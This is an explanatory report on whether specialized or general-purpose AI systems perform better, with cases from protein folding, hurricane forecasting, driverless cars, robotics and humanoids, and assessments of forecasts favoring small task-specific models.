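AlphaFold 2 has knowledge of biology and geometry built into its design. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 tend to change together from one species to another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.

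The network then keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a chain of 300. It revises each entry using the entries that link both positions to a third, since the three distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, A and C can't be more than 10 units apart. Finally, it treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and moves the pieces into place, using calculations that produce the same shape whichever way the protein is facing.

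A general language model has none of AlphaFold's machinery for predicting protein structure. It reads the protein as a string of letters and would have to write out thousands of coordinates, each consistent with all the others. At the 2024 round of CASP, the recurring test of structure prediction methods, the leading groups still built on AlphaFold, and none of them replaced it with a general language model.

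AlphaFold has become broader and less dependent on hand-designed parts. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its designers replaced the final stage with diffusion, a generic method that starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into a plausible arrangement. They also dropped the special treatment of orientation and instead trained the network on randomly rotated examples. These changes give some support to Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge, but AlphaFold 3 is still a specialized system for molecules.

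### Hurricanes

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model instead used decades of weather records to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and records of thousands of past storms to learn how cyclones behave.

In September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths had been up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. He used figures for the Atlantic and Pacific through September 6, compiled by a former branch chief at the center. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that the model was still ahead in mid-October, based on preliminary data.

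*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's forecasters began incorporating the model into official forecasts in 2025. So they could see the model's prediction, along with many other predictions, and still did worse on average than the model alone.

Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, was a good test because the models disagreed. The main physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest.

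The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and the best strength forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. The model's forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. The center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours.

Training a model specifically on weather did not guarantee good forecasts. The European weather agency's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but according to Local 10, its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming average behavior for the time and place. Developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to about a third of its previous level in tests on past storms.

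DeepMind's model only forecasts the weather, but it is broader than some of the systems it overtook. Forecasters used to rely on global models for a storm's path and on detailed local models for its strength, because neither kind did both well. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* presents the newer model as a way to predict both with one system.

### Driving

In 2016 the One Hundred Year Study's panel expected self-driving cars to be one of the main targeted uses of AI by 2030. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had.

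The human rate is adjusted upward because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so it accounts for only a small part of the difference. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

An independent study by IIHS, a research group funded by US insurers, also found a large advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. But MIT researcher Bryan Reimer said in an interview for Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record come from versions it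 no longer uses.

The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars have had the most trouble with regulators. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. The company said there had been no injuries or collisions.

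Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It suspended freeway rides after similar incidents in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over software that could let them drive into a closed construction zone, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Also in July, the head of the US road safety regulator described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

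McCarthy objected that the automatic landing system depended on a prepared runway, and a similar objection applies to Waymo's cars. They do very well in ordinary traffic but have more trouble when people temporarily change how a road works. Waymo's remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so the specialized system still has a more general intelligence, a person, as backup.

### Tables, pulses and database settings

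The record is more mixed for other kinds of numerical data. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 methods on 56 tables. The tasks were predicting one column from the others, filling in missing values and generating realistic artificial records. The study's "generalists" handle all three tasks but only for tables, so they are much narrower than language models.

Wang and colleagues compared single generalists with sets of specialists, one for each task. The specialists were better on fidelity, which measures how closely the artificial or completed data match the statistics of the real table. Some generalists were better on utility, which measures how useful the data are for training a prediction model. A hospital that wants artificial patient records could therefore choose a specialist if it plans to publish statistics, or one of those generalists if it plans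 to train a prediction model.

The pulse sensor in a smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as blood flows. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on pulse signals with more general models trained on many kinds of measurements over time, such as electricity use and road traffic. The 23 tests included detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure.

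The pulse models did best overall, but not on every test. Their advantage was clearest when the researchers left each model as it was and trained only a small final layer for the task, and it shrank when they retrained the whole model. On some clinical measurements, much simpler programs did better than either kind of foundation model, though most used only 37 hand-chosen features of the pulse, such as its average width.

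A foundation model for one domain, like BloombergGPT, can lose to simple single-task programs on some tests and to a well-adapted broader model on others.

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound, a 303-million-parameter model trained on retinal images, with networks less than a tenth of its size that were first trained on ordinary photographs. All the models were then trained further on four eye-disease tasks. RETFound justified its larger size only for grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, where it reached 71.15% accuracy. For swelling caused by diabetes, the best small network scored 99.24% and RETFound 99.06%.

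Such small gaps are weak evidence, especially since the researchers reported each model's best result on the data they used to monitor training. But only clearly better results would have justified RETFound's size, and it didn't achieve them on most of the tasks.

Database tuning is a better case for specialized systems. A database has many settings, such as how much memory to reserve and which indexes to build. In the December 2025 webcast with Stonebraker, Pavlo said that algorithms built to choose these settings do two to three times better than language models. The best one takes about 50 minutes, while ChatGPT produces its suggestions in 15. The extra 35 minutes hardly matter for a database that will run for months, but they could matter a great deal during an outage. Pavlo has a commercial interest in the comparison because he founded a company that sells automated tuning.

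### What the winners have in common

A fixed goal, plentiful data, unusual inputs, or tight limits on speed and safety can each help a specialized system, and people often cite these features to explain why these systems succeeded. None of them reliably predicts whether a specialized or a general-purpose system will do better.

Specialized systems have kept their lead in chess, but general models have overtaken specialists such as o1-ioi in programming contests and AlphaProof in formal proofs. All three tasks have fixed goals and automatic checking, so those features don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that writing programs and proofs draws on ideas from many subjects, while knowing more chemistry or law doesn't improve chess play.

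Chess engines can generate unlimited data by playing against themselves. AlphaFold 2 had only about 170,000 known protein structures to learn from, few by the standards of modern AI, but it succeeded because its design made good use of each one. Plentiful data can help general models just as easily. Written text is more abundant than almost any other kind of data, and general models took over most language tasks.

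Unusual inputs seem to explain only part of why narrow systems kept their lead. They seem to help weather models, which read grids of temperatures and winds, and driving systems, which read camera, radar and laser data. But Stockfish still beats language models at chess, even though any of them can read a position written as one short line of text. Retinal scans look nothing like ordinary photographs, yet networks first trained on such photographs did about as well as the retinal model RETFound on most tasks.

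Speed and safety matter most in driving. At 65 miles an hour a car travels about 95 feet every second, so a general model doesn't have time to reason through the situation in writing. Hurricane forecasters have much more time, since they update their forecasts every few hours, but they still use a specialized system. In database tuning, the specialized system is slower than the general one.

The four leading specialists may have kept their lead because they all do a large amount of calculation that is hard to put into words. Stockfish compares thousands of positions, AlphaFold adjusts tens of thousands of distances, and weather and driving systems process streams of measurements. Language models learn little about these calculations from text. This advantage isn't permanent, because developers can add the missing data to a general model's training. Intern-S1-Pro, a broad scientific model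 from Shanghai, beat a smaller biology specialist after training on the same data.

### Specialists as tools

A general model can also get an answer from a specialized program by running it. The developer gives the model a short description of each available program and the format for requests. If a user asks what to play in a chess position, the model writes a request containing the position. Ordinary software passes the request to Stockfish and adds the engine's best move, score and expected continuation to the conversation. The model then explains the move to the user, which Stockfish can't do.

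Pavlo expects a reasoning model to detect that a database has slowed down, identify the likely cause and choose a program to fix it, such as another language model or a dedicated tuning algorithm. This is close to the "big switch" that AI researchers discussed around 1970, with a language model as the switch.

Stonebraker wants a system based on SQL, rather than a language model, to divide each question among the data sources, because databases are already good at choosing an efficient order for such steps. On the same webcast, he said that the language models his team had tried on MIT's internal records answered none of the users' real questions correctly. With various aids, including being told which tables to consult, they got about 30% right. Language models have improved since then, but his results illustrate a general weakness of tool use, since even a perfect tool gives the wrong answer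 if the model sends it the wrong request.

Queen reduces that risk by giving its language model direct access to the Leela network's internal calculations, so the model doesn't have to describe the position to a separate program. Queen can explain its moves, but it rates 290 points below the Leela network alone.

General models can run existing specialized systems and also write new ones. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave several models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. People have spent years on the best StarCraft programs, so this is weak evidence about what general models could do with more than an hour.

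The forecast that specialized systems would perform better than general ones has held so far in chess and protein structure, where general models exist for comparison. The forecast that people would use many separate systems has held only in part, because a user may now talk to one general model that runs the others as tools. Similarly, most drivers stopped buying separate navigation units once their phones could do the job, but every smartphone contains a specialized circuit for satellite positioning, and manufacturers now make far more of those circuits than they did when navigation was a separate product.

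## Single-purpose robots, general robot models and humanoids, 1990 to 2026

Generality is harder to achieve in robots than in software because a robot can take over another machine's work only if its body can do that work. A phone, by contrast, could replace the navigation unit because it already had a screen and a processor. Forecasts about general-purpose robots predict both whether a single program can control many tasks and whether a single kind of body can carry them out.

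### Moravec's timetable

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that mass-produced, general-purpose robots would arrive between about 2000 and 2010. These "universal robots" would do for physical work what personal computers did for data, and like PCs they would need different software for each job. They would start in factories, where they would be cheaper and more versatile than the robots they replaced, and later they would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook meals. Robots of the 2010s would learn from rewards and punishments, those of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in simulation, and those of the 2030s would have most human abilities.

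Moravec based these dates on computing power. He estimated that a computer needed a billion calculations a second to match the human retina, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. The first universal robots would need about a billion, roughly a thousand times what a desktop computer could do in 1991.

Moravec soon moved the deadline. In *Robots*, a talk from the early 2000s, he expected small specialized vacuum cleaners around 2005, "utility robots" that could run several programs in 2015, and universal robots in 2020. An earlier version had no separate 2015 stage, but it also put the vacuum cleaner first, followed by larger machines that could do several tasks and would eventually become universal robots. So even a leading advocate of general-purpose robots expected specialized ones to reach homes first.

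Computers improved at least as fast as Moravec had hoped. An Nvidia H100, the chip that runs some of today's robot models, does roughly a quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. That is about a million times what he thought a universal robot would need, and 100 times his estimate for the brain. He also correctly predicted that developers would train robots with rewards and in simulation. But no company sells a robot that can do most household chores, and both of his deadlines have passed, even if each is extended by 30%.

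### Machines that found buyers

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who sat on the One Hundred Year Study's first panel, has sold both single-purpose and general-purpose robots. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and only cleaned floors. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The early ones moved around without a map. In his talk, Moravec had described a vacuum cleaner that would map the home and empty its own dust bag by 2010, but a Roomba that did both arrived only in 2018. General-purpose robots played no part in iRobot's bankruptcy in December 2025, which came after it lost much of its market to cheaper robot vacuum cleaners from China.

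Warehouse robots were similarly narrow. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose machines slid under a set of shelves and carried it to a worker. They navigated by markers on the floor of an area that people stayed out of, so they relied on prepared surroundings, as McCarthy had said the automatic landing system did. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, though by then it used several kinds.

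The industrial robot arm is harder to classify because it is general hardware that may spend years on one job. The same arm can weld, paint or pack, but an engineer programs its movements and fits a tool for each task. Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of the simple two-fingered gripper. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024.

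Robots intended for many jobs sold in far smaller numbers than single-purpose ones. In 2010 Willow Garage, a California laboratory, introduced the PR2, a $400,000 robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Researchers programmed it to fold towels and fetch drinks, but it was too expensive for most other buyers, and the laboratory closed within four years. The laboratory's free software, the Robot Operating System, was used much more widely than the robot.

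Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, sold a two-armed robot called Baxter for about $22,000, and later the one-armed Sawyer. Workers could teach Baxter a job by moving its arms. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that Rethink delivered thousands of these robots between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory ran for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous operation. Rethink nevertheless closed in 2018. SoftBank's talking robot Pepper greeted customers in shops. SoftBank made about 27,000 of them before stopping production in 2020. By Brooks's count, iRobot put about 2,000 cleaning robots in homes for every Pepper.

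These robots could make many different movements but came with few useful skills. Someone had to program or teach them each new task, often for one customer, so the buyer paid for flexibility that the software couldn't use. A robot that learned many tasks from shared data could remove much of the cost of this programming and teaching.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A general robot model is a foundation model that controls how robots move. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already recognize objects such as a fridge. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, mostly while people control them remotely.

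*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, with up to six earlier frames from each, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", often with a smaller next step such as "open the fridge door". The larger part of the model, with four billion parameters, processes these inputs. A smaller part, with 860 million, produces the next 50 motor commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a new set based on fresh pictures, so the model can correct the movement within about half a second if a shirt slips.

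The model produces the commands by a method called flow matching. During training, the computer takes a recorded movement A and a set of random numbers ε, and mixes them as

x = (1 − t)ε + tA,

where t is between 0 and 1. The network sees x, t, the pictures and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the real movement. In use, the model starts from new random numbers and takes five steps, each covering a fifth of the way in the predicted direction.

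A simpler model that predicted the average movement could fail badly. If half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would go straight into the vase. With flow matching, different random numbers lead to different complete movements, so the robot can go left or right.

Recordings from different robots can interfere with each other in a similar way. The best grip for a short, light arm may be impossible for a long, heavy one, and a careless operator's habits can spoil what the model learned from a careful operator. But the robots also have a lot in common. Any robot that loads a microwave has to open the door first, and the edge of a towel looks much the same to all their cameras.

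Ai and colleagues reduced the interference by labeling the recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, they prompted the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. To test the labels, they trained eight models on recordings of laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data, with and without labels. Adding worse recordings kept improving the model when the data was labeled, but could make it worse when it wasn't.

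Task variety also helped. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

### What the controlled trials found

In 2023 a group of laboratories pooled recordings of more than a million robot movements, from 22 types of robot, in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. At laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on a mixture of these recordings succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their robots. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the model did no better than one of the same design trained only on that laboratory's robot, but a much larger model trained on the mixture did better. The researchers didn't fine-tune either model for each test, but the training data included recordings from the robots they tested.

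Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its general models learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own recordings of more than 500 tasks. The specialist models had the same design, but each learned a single task from scratch. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, normally 50 for each task, model and set of conditions. The people running the trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot, and they matched the starting position of every object to a reference picture. With 50 trials, a measured success rate of 50% could still be off by about 14 points either way, so the combined results are more reliable than those for single tasks.

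Without fine-tuning, the general model did about as well as the specialists in simulation and worse in the standard real-world test. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt the model's performance. After fine-tuning on one task at a time, the general model beat the specialists overall, both on tasks from its earlier training and on new ones. Its advantage in simulation was clearest in unfamiliar conditions, where it did significantly better on 10 of 16 familiar tasks, compared with 3 of 16 in normal conditions.

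Fine-tuning also reduced the amount of data needed for a new task. At setting a breakfast table, a general model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a specialist trained on all of them. The specialist never completed the task. But on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only about a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position.

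The Toyota winners were specialists built from a generalist, which fits Drexler's later view that generality makes specialization easier. Physical Intelligence went further by testing π0.7 without fine-tuning it for any task. Ai and colleagues compared it with the company's earlier specialists, each trained for one job, such as making espresso, building boxes or folding laundry. π0.7 roughly matched them all and was faster than they were at building boxes and at the hardest laundry task.

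This comparison favors the general model in two ways. Some of π0.7's training data came from the specialists, so it learned partly by copying them, and a version trained without any recordings of earlier models at work did significantly worse. The specialists were also built on an older base model, π0.6, so the comparison can't show whether a fine-tuned π0.7 would beat the plain one. Language model comparisons often have the same flaw.

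General models still absorbed specialized skills strikingly fast. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed a humanoid "Olympics" of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced, under the title "Robot Olympics", that it had solved several very hard tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. About four months later, π0.7 did several of the company's Olympic tasks without fine-tuning, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt right side out, and scored about as well as the fine-tuned versions.

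π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that "new" is hard to define with so much training data. The model couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used records of that coaching to train a second model that gave the instructions instead.

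A robot that succeeds 70% of the time is impressive in a research trial but of little use in a factory. If a job has five stages and the robot succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the job only 59% of the time. A conventional arm that repeats one programmed movement can run for days without an error if every part arrives in the right place.

### General software on ordinary arms

The robots in the π0.7 trials had one or two arms with two-fingered grippers, and some had wheels. None had legs or human-like hands. General software can therefore succeed in robots without general-purpose bodies, and a factory arm can succeed without such software.

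| Body | Software | Example | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for one job | Built for one job | Roomba | 55 million cleaning robots in homes |
| General arm | Programmed for one job | Factory arm | About 542,000 installed in 2024 |
| General arm | General model | π0.7 | Mostly trials |
| Humanoid | Mixed | Robots from Figure, Tesla and Agility | Small deployments and research |

A shirt-folding test provides the strongest evidence that software can transfer from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mainly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms. Its model π0.7 folded a shirt with the UR5e arms 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, also using these arms to fold a shirt for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. Operators of the small arms had usually tilted the gripper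 to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

The operators made only 30 attempts in total and had no practice, so their score is uncertain. They also worked through a machine, and would have found the job very easy with their own hands. The software adapted well to an unfamiliar robot, but the result doesn't show that robots fold shirts as well as people do.

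Physical Intelligence (2026) wants other companies to build on its models as app developers build on language models, and expects this to produce an explosion of new uses. If that works, it could help companies that make specialized robot bodies. A start-up that designs a machine for picking strawberries would no longer have to develop all its own software, so it would need fewer sales to break even. Robots might then vary more in shape while sharing more software.

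### The bet on humanoids

Builders of humanoids expect the opposite. The chief executive of Figure, an American humanoid company, argues that the world could have either millions of different robots for separate tasks or one humanoid that does millions of tasks. A humanoid could use stairs, doors and tools designed for people, and its maker could spread the development cost over one enormous market, which is also the argument for the PC. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that the remaining work was a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reports. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion that September, according to Fortune (2025).

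Brooks replied in his September 2025 essay that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. His main argument was that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in an experiment at Umeå University, a woman who took seven seconds to pick up and light a match needed four times as long after an anesthetic numbed her fingertips. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots mainly on videos of people working, which don't record what the hands feel.

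Brooks also answered the objection that learning from raw data had already worked for speech, images and text. He argued that in all three cases engineers first converted the data into a form that people had developed for sending words or pictures to one another. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

A researcher who commented on the essay drew a different lesson from the match experiment. The woman had used her sense of touch all her life, yet found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. The commenter's laboratory had also built soft robot hands that could manipulate objects without sensors. π0.7 is further evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, since it peels vegetables and folds laundry using only cameras and joint positions. But a two-fingered gripper can do these tasks. Finding a key by feel in a bag, which people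 do easily, would be a much better test of his claim.

Brooks's second argument concerned safety. Humanoids use powerful motors to balance, and their legs can swing violently when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and falls about twice as far, so its fall releases about 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized walking robot. An emergency stop button, which is standard on industrial robots, can increase the danger by making a balancing robot collapse. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics replied that its humanoid, Digit, could work behind barriers for now, and gave two years, or late 2027, as a conservative estimate for making it safe around people in industrial settings.

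Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots as an alternative to humanoids. He writes that investors asked why the company bothered when humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. Brooks would gain if that prediction failed. Huang's company sells chips for training robots, so he would gain if the prediction came true.

Some humanoid makers had become more cautious by the end of 2025. Brooks quotes a December *Wall Street Journal* article in which Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work".

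### How many humanoids are working?

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese. That is about one for every 40 industrial robots installed the year before. The number doing paid work is smaller, because many go to laboratories, exhibitions and centers that collect training data.

In one of the few published work rates, Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. The robots placed the parts on a fixture, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Agility reported the same month that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, or roughly 270 per working day since the contract began about 17 months earlier. Both counts come from the robots' makers, and neither includes what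 the work cost or how often people had to step in, so they can't show whether a conveyor or a fixed loading machine would have been cheaper.

At both sites the humanoid repeated a narrow job, which was sensible for an early trial but didn't use the main advantage of a general-purpose body. A humanoid that only moves boxes has to compete with machines built for that job, which don't need legs.

Brooks mentions that the head of one humanoid robot company predicted humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Worldwide shipments, starting from 13,000 in 2025, would have to nearly quadruple every year for five years, even if every robot went to an American home. By comparison, SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers remarkable.

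### Scoring Moravec, Brooks and the humanoid makers

Brooks has graded his 2018 forecasts every January, which is rare among forecasters. In 2026 he concluded that they had held up "pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic. But he worded most of his robotics forecasts as "no earlier than" a given year, and such a forecast fails only if the technology arrives early. His forecast for dexterous hands also has a latest date, so slow progress could prove it wrong too.

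| Forecast | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991: universal robots will appear by about 2010 and replace older factory robots | Deployment | Failed |
| Moravec, early 2000s: specialized home vacuum cleaners will come first, around 2005 | Deployment | Held |
| Moravec, early 2000s: universal robots will do most simple chores by 2020 | Performance | Failed |
| Brooks, 2018: no laboratory robot will get around a cluttered home with steps before 2026 | Performance | Held |
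| Brooks, 2018: no robot on the market will help the elderly with several physical tasks before 2028 | Deployment | Still open, but very likely to hold |
| Brooks, 2018: dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Deployment | Still open |
| Huang, 2025: the remaining work on humanoids will take a few years | Performance | Still open |
| Brooks, 2025: no profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | Deployment | Still open |

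The elder-care forecast doesn't help the case for specialized robots either. In 2018 Brooks thought that single-purpose machines, such as one that helps a person out of bed, might arrive before a general assistant. By mid-2026 he knew of no reliable demonstration of a robot doing even one such task. Lifting a frail person safely is hard even for a robot that does nothing else.

Brooks's best evidence for specialization is suction grippers, which have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles since 2018, while hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly. Shipping companies choose plastic bags that suction grippers can lift without tearing them. He now suspects that robot dexterity in general "may turn out to be special purpose", with different hands for fruit, clothing and small mechanical parts.

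For software, the evidence points toward general-purpose systems. In 1973 Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage, but π0.7 can fold laundry and make espresso with the same parameters. It performs about as well as specialist models on tasks from its training, though specialized machines and single-job programs still do nearly all the paid work.

The forecasts about humanoids may become impossible to score because the word "humanoid" may come to cover specialized robots too. Brooks expects the successful robots of about 2040 to have wheels, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups. He thinks they will take many forms for different jobs, but that people will call them all humanoids. He already uses the word for Baxter, which had no legs and stood on a pedestal. If others use it as broadly, a warehouse full of specialized machines could count as a success for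 the humanoid companies.

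## Current forecasts of small models and bounded services, 2023 to 2026

In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler expected leading AI systems to combine several models. Other forecasters have since gone further, predicting that small or specialized models will handle most tasks. By then general models had overtaken specialists such as BloombergGPT, so the newer forecasts depend more on how much general models cost to run and how hard they are to control than on what they can't do.

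### Gartner's predictions

Gartner (2025), a technology research firm, published the most specific of these forecasts on April 9, 2025. It predicted that by 2027 organizations would use small, task-specific AI models "at least three times more" than general-purpose language models, measured by usage volume. Gartner reasoned that general models lose accuracy on tasks that require knowledge of a particular business, and that smaller models answer faster and need less computing power.

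Gartner's forecast has a number and a date, but Gartner didn't define usage volume. Suppose an agent, a program in which a language model works through a job in several steps, makes ten requests. Eight go to a small model and use 500 tokens each, and two go to a large model and use 20,000 each. The small model handles four times as many requests but a tenth as many tokens, so the forecast would hold if usage were measured in requests and fail if it were measured in tokens.

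"Task-specific" is also unclear. Banks have long used small models to check card payments for fraud, and if those count, the forecast may already have been true when Gartner published it. Gartner also wrote that companies can create specialized models by fine-tuning a large model or by having it look up company documents before it answers, so a general model would count as specialized once a company connected it to its files.

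In July 2025 Gartner (2025) added that more than half of the generative AI models that enterprises use would be domain-specific by 2027, up from 1% in 2024. This forecast counts models rather than usage, so a company that sent 99% of its requests to one general model and the rest to two small domain-specific models would still fit it. In the same announcement, the analyst Arunasree Cheparthi expected foundation models to remain the largest area of spending "in the coming years", a forecast that favors general systems.

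"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. If it means the end, and the tolerance is 30% of the forecast's span, the April prediction would still count if it came true as late as October 2028. Gartner has an interest in the outcome because it sells advice on choosing AI products, which is worth more to clients with many models to choose from.

### Small models for agents

In June 2025 Nvidia researchers published *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small language model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user's agents. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

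The researchers argue mainly that agents use only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. An agent that books meetings may call its model thousands of times to pull dates out of e-mails and return them in a fixed format. The developer has already written careful instructions to stop the model from doing anything else, so a small model fine-tuned for that one step should be good enough. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

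The paper also describes how a company could switch from a large model to small ones. The company records the requests its agents send to the large model and the responses they get, removes personal information, and groups similar requests to find recurring tasks. It then fine-tunes a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 of the recorded examples, and repeats the process as its needs change.

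The researchers estimated how many requests small models could take over in three open-source agents: 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer using images of the screen. They based these estimates on which tasks looked routine, and did not test them by running the agents on small models. Even the highest estimate is below the 75% of requests that Gartner's threefold ratio would require.

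The researchers conceded that large providers might still be cheaper because they can keep their machines busy. A small model that costs a twentieth as much per request on a fully used machine saves nothing if its machine is idle 95% of the time. They considered the question unsettled and declined to give a timeline for adoption.

Nvidia has commercial interests on both sides. The researchers cite several of its small models and software products as evidence, but the company also sells the chips that run the largest models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey published a few months later, took the same position and recommended large models only for the hardest cases, such as judgments that affect safety.

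### Marcus and LeCun

In October 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in *The New York Times* for specialized AI. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he quotes his article's central recommendation, that the industry should concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". He gave Waymo and Google DeepMind as good examples. He also cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that had piloted generative AI saw little or no return, but this result doesn't show that narrow tools would have done better there.

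Marcus recommended a course of action "at least for now", so later events can't show that he was wrong about which systems would win. According to the biographical note in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he founded a machine learning company that Uber later bought.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more theoretical argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say that evolution and markets both favor designs suited to a particular niche, and that AI will follow the same pattern. They conclude that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

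They allow that a system that did both jobs could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different requests to different parts of its network. Many large language models already work roughly like this, so one commercial model that did both jobs very well might not count against their view.

The paper's goal for AI is also broader than its title suggests. It proposes building systems that can quickly learn any useful task and exceed people at it, and measuring progress by how fast they learn. Most people would call such a system very general, even if it specialized each time it learned something. The disagreement is mainly about whether one finished model should do everything. General robot models that developers fine-tune for single tasks already fit the paper's proposal fairly well.

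LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The paper recommends world models as a promising route to fast learning.

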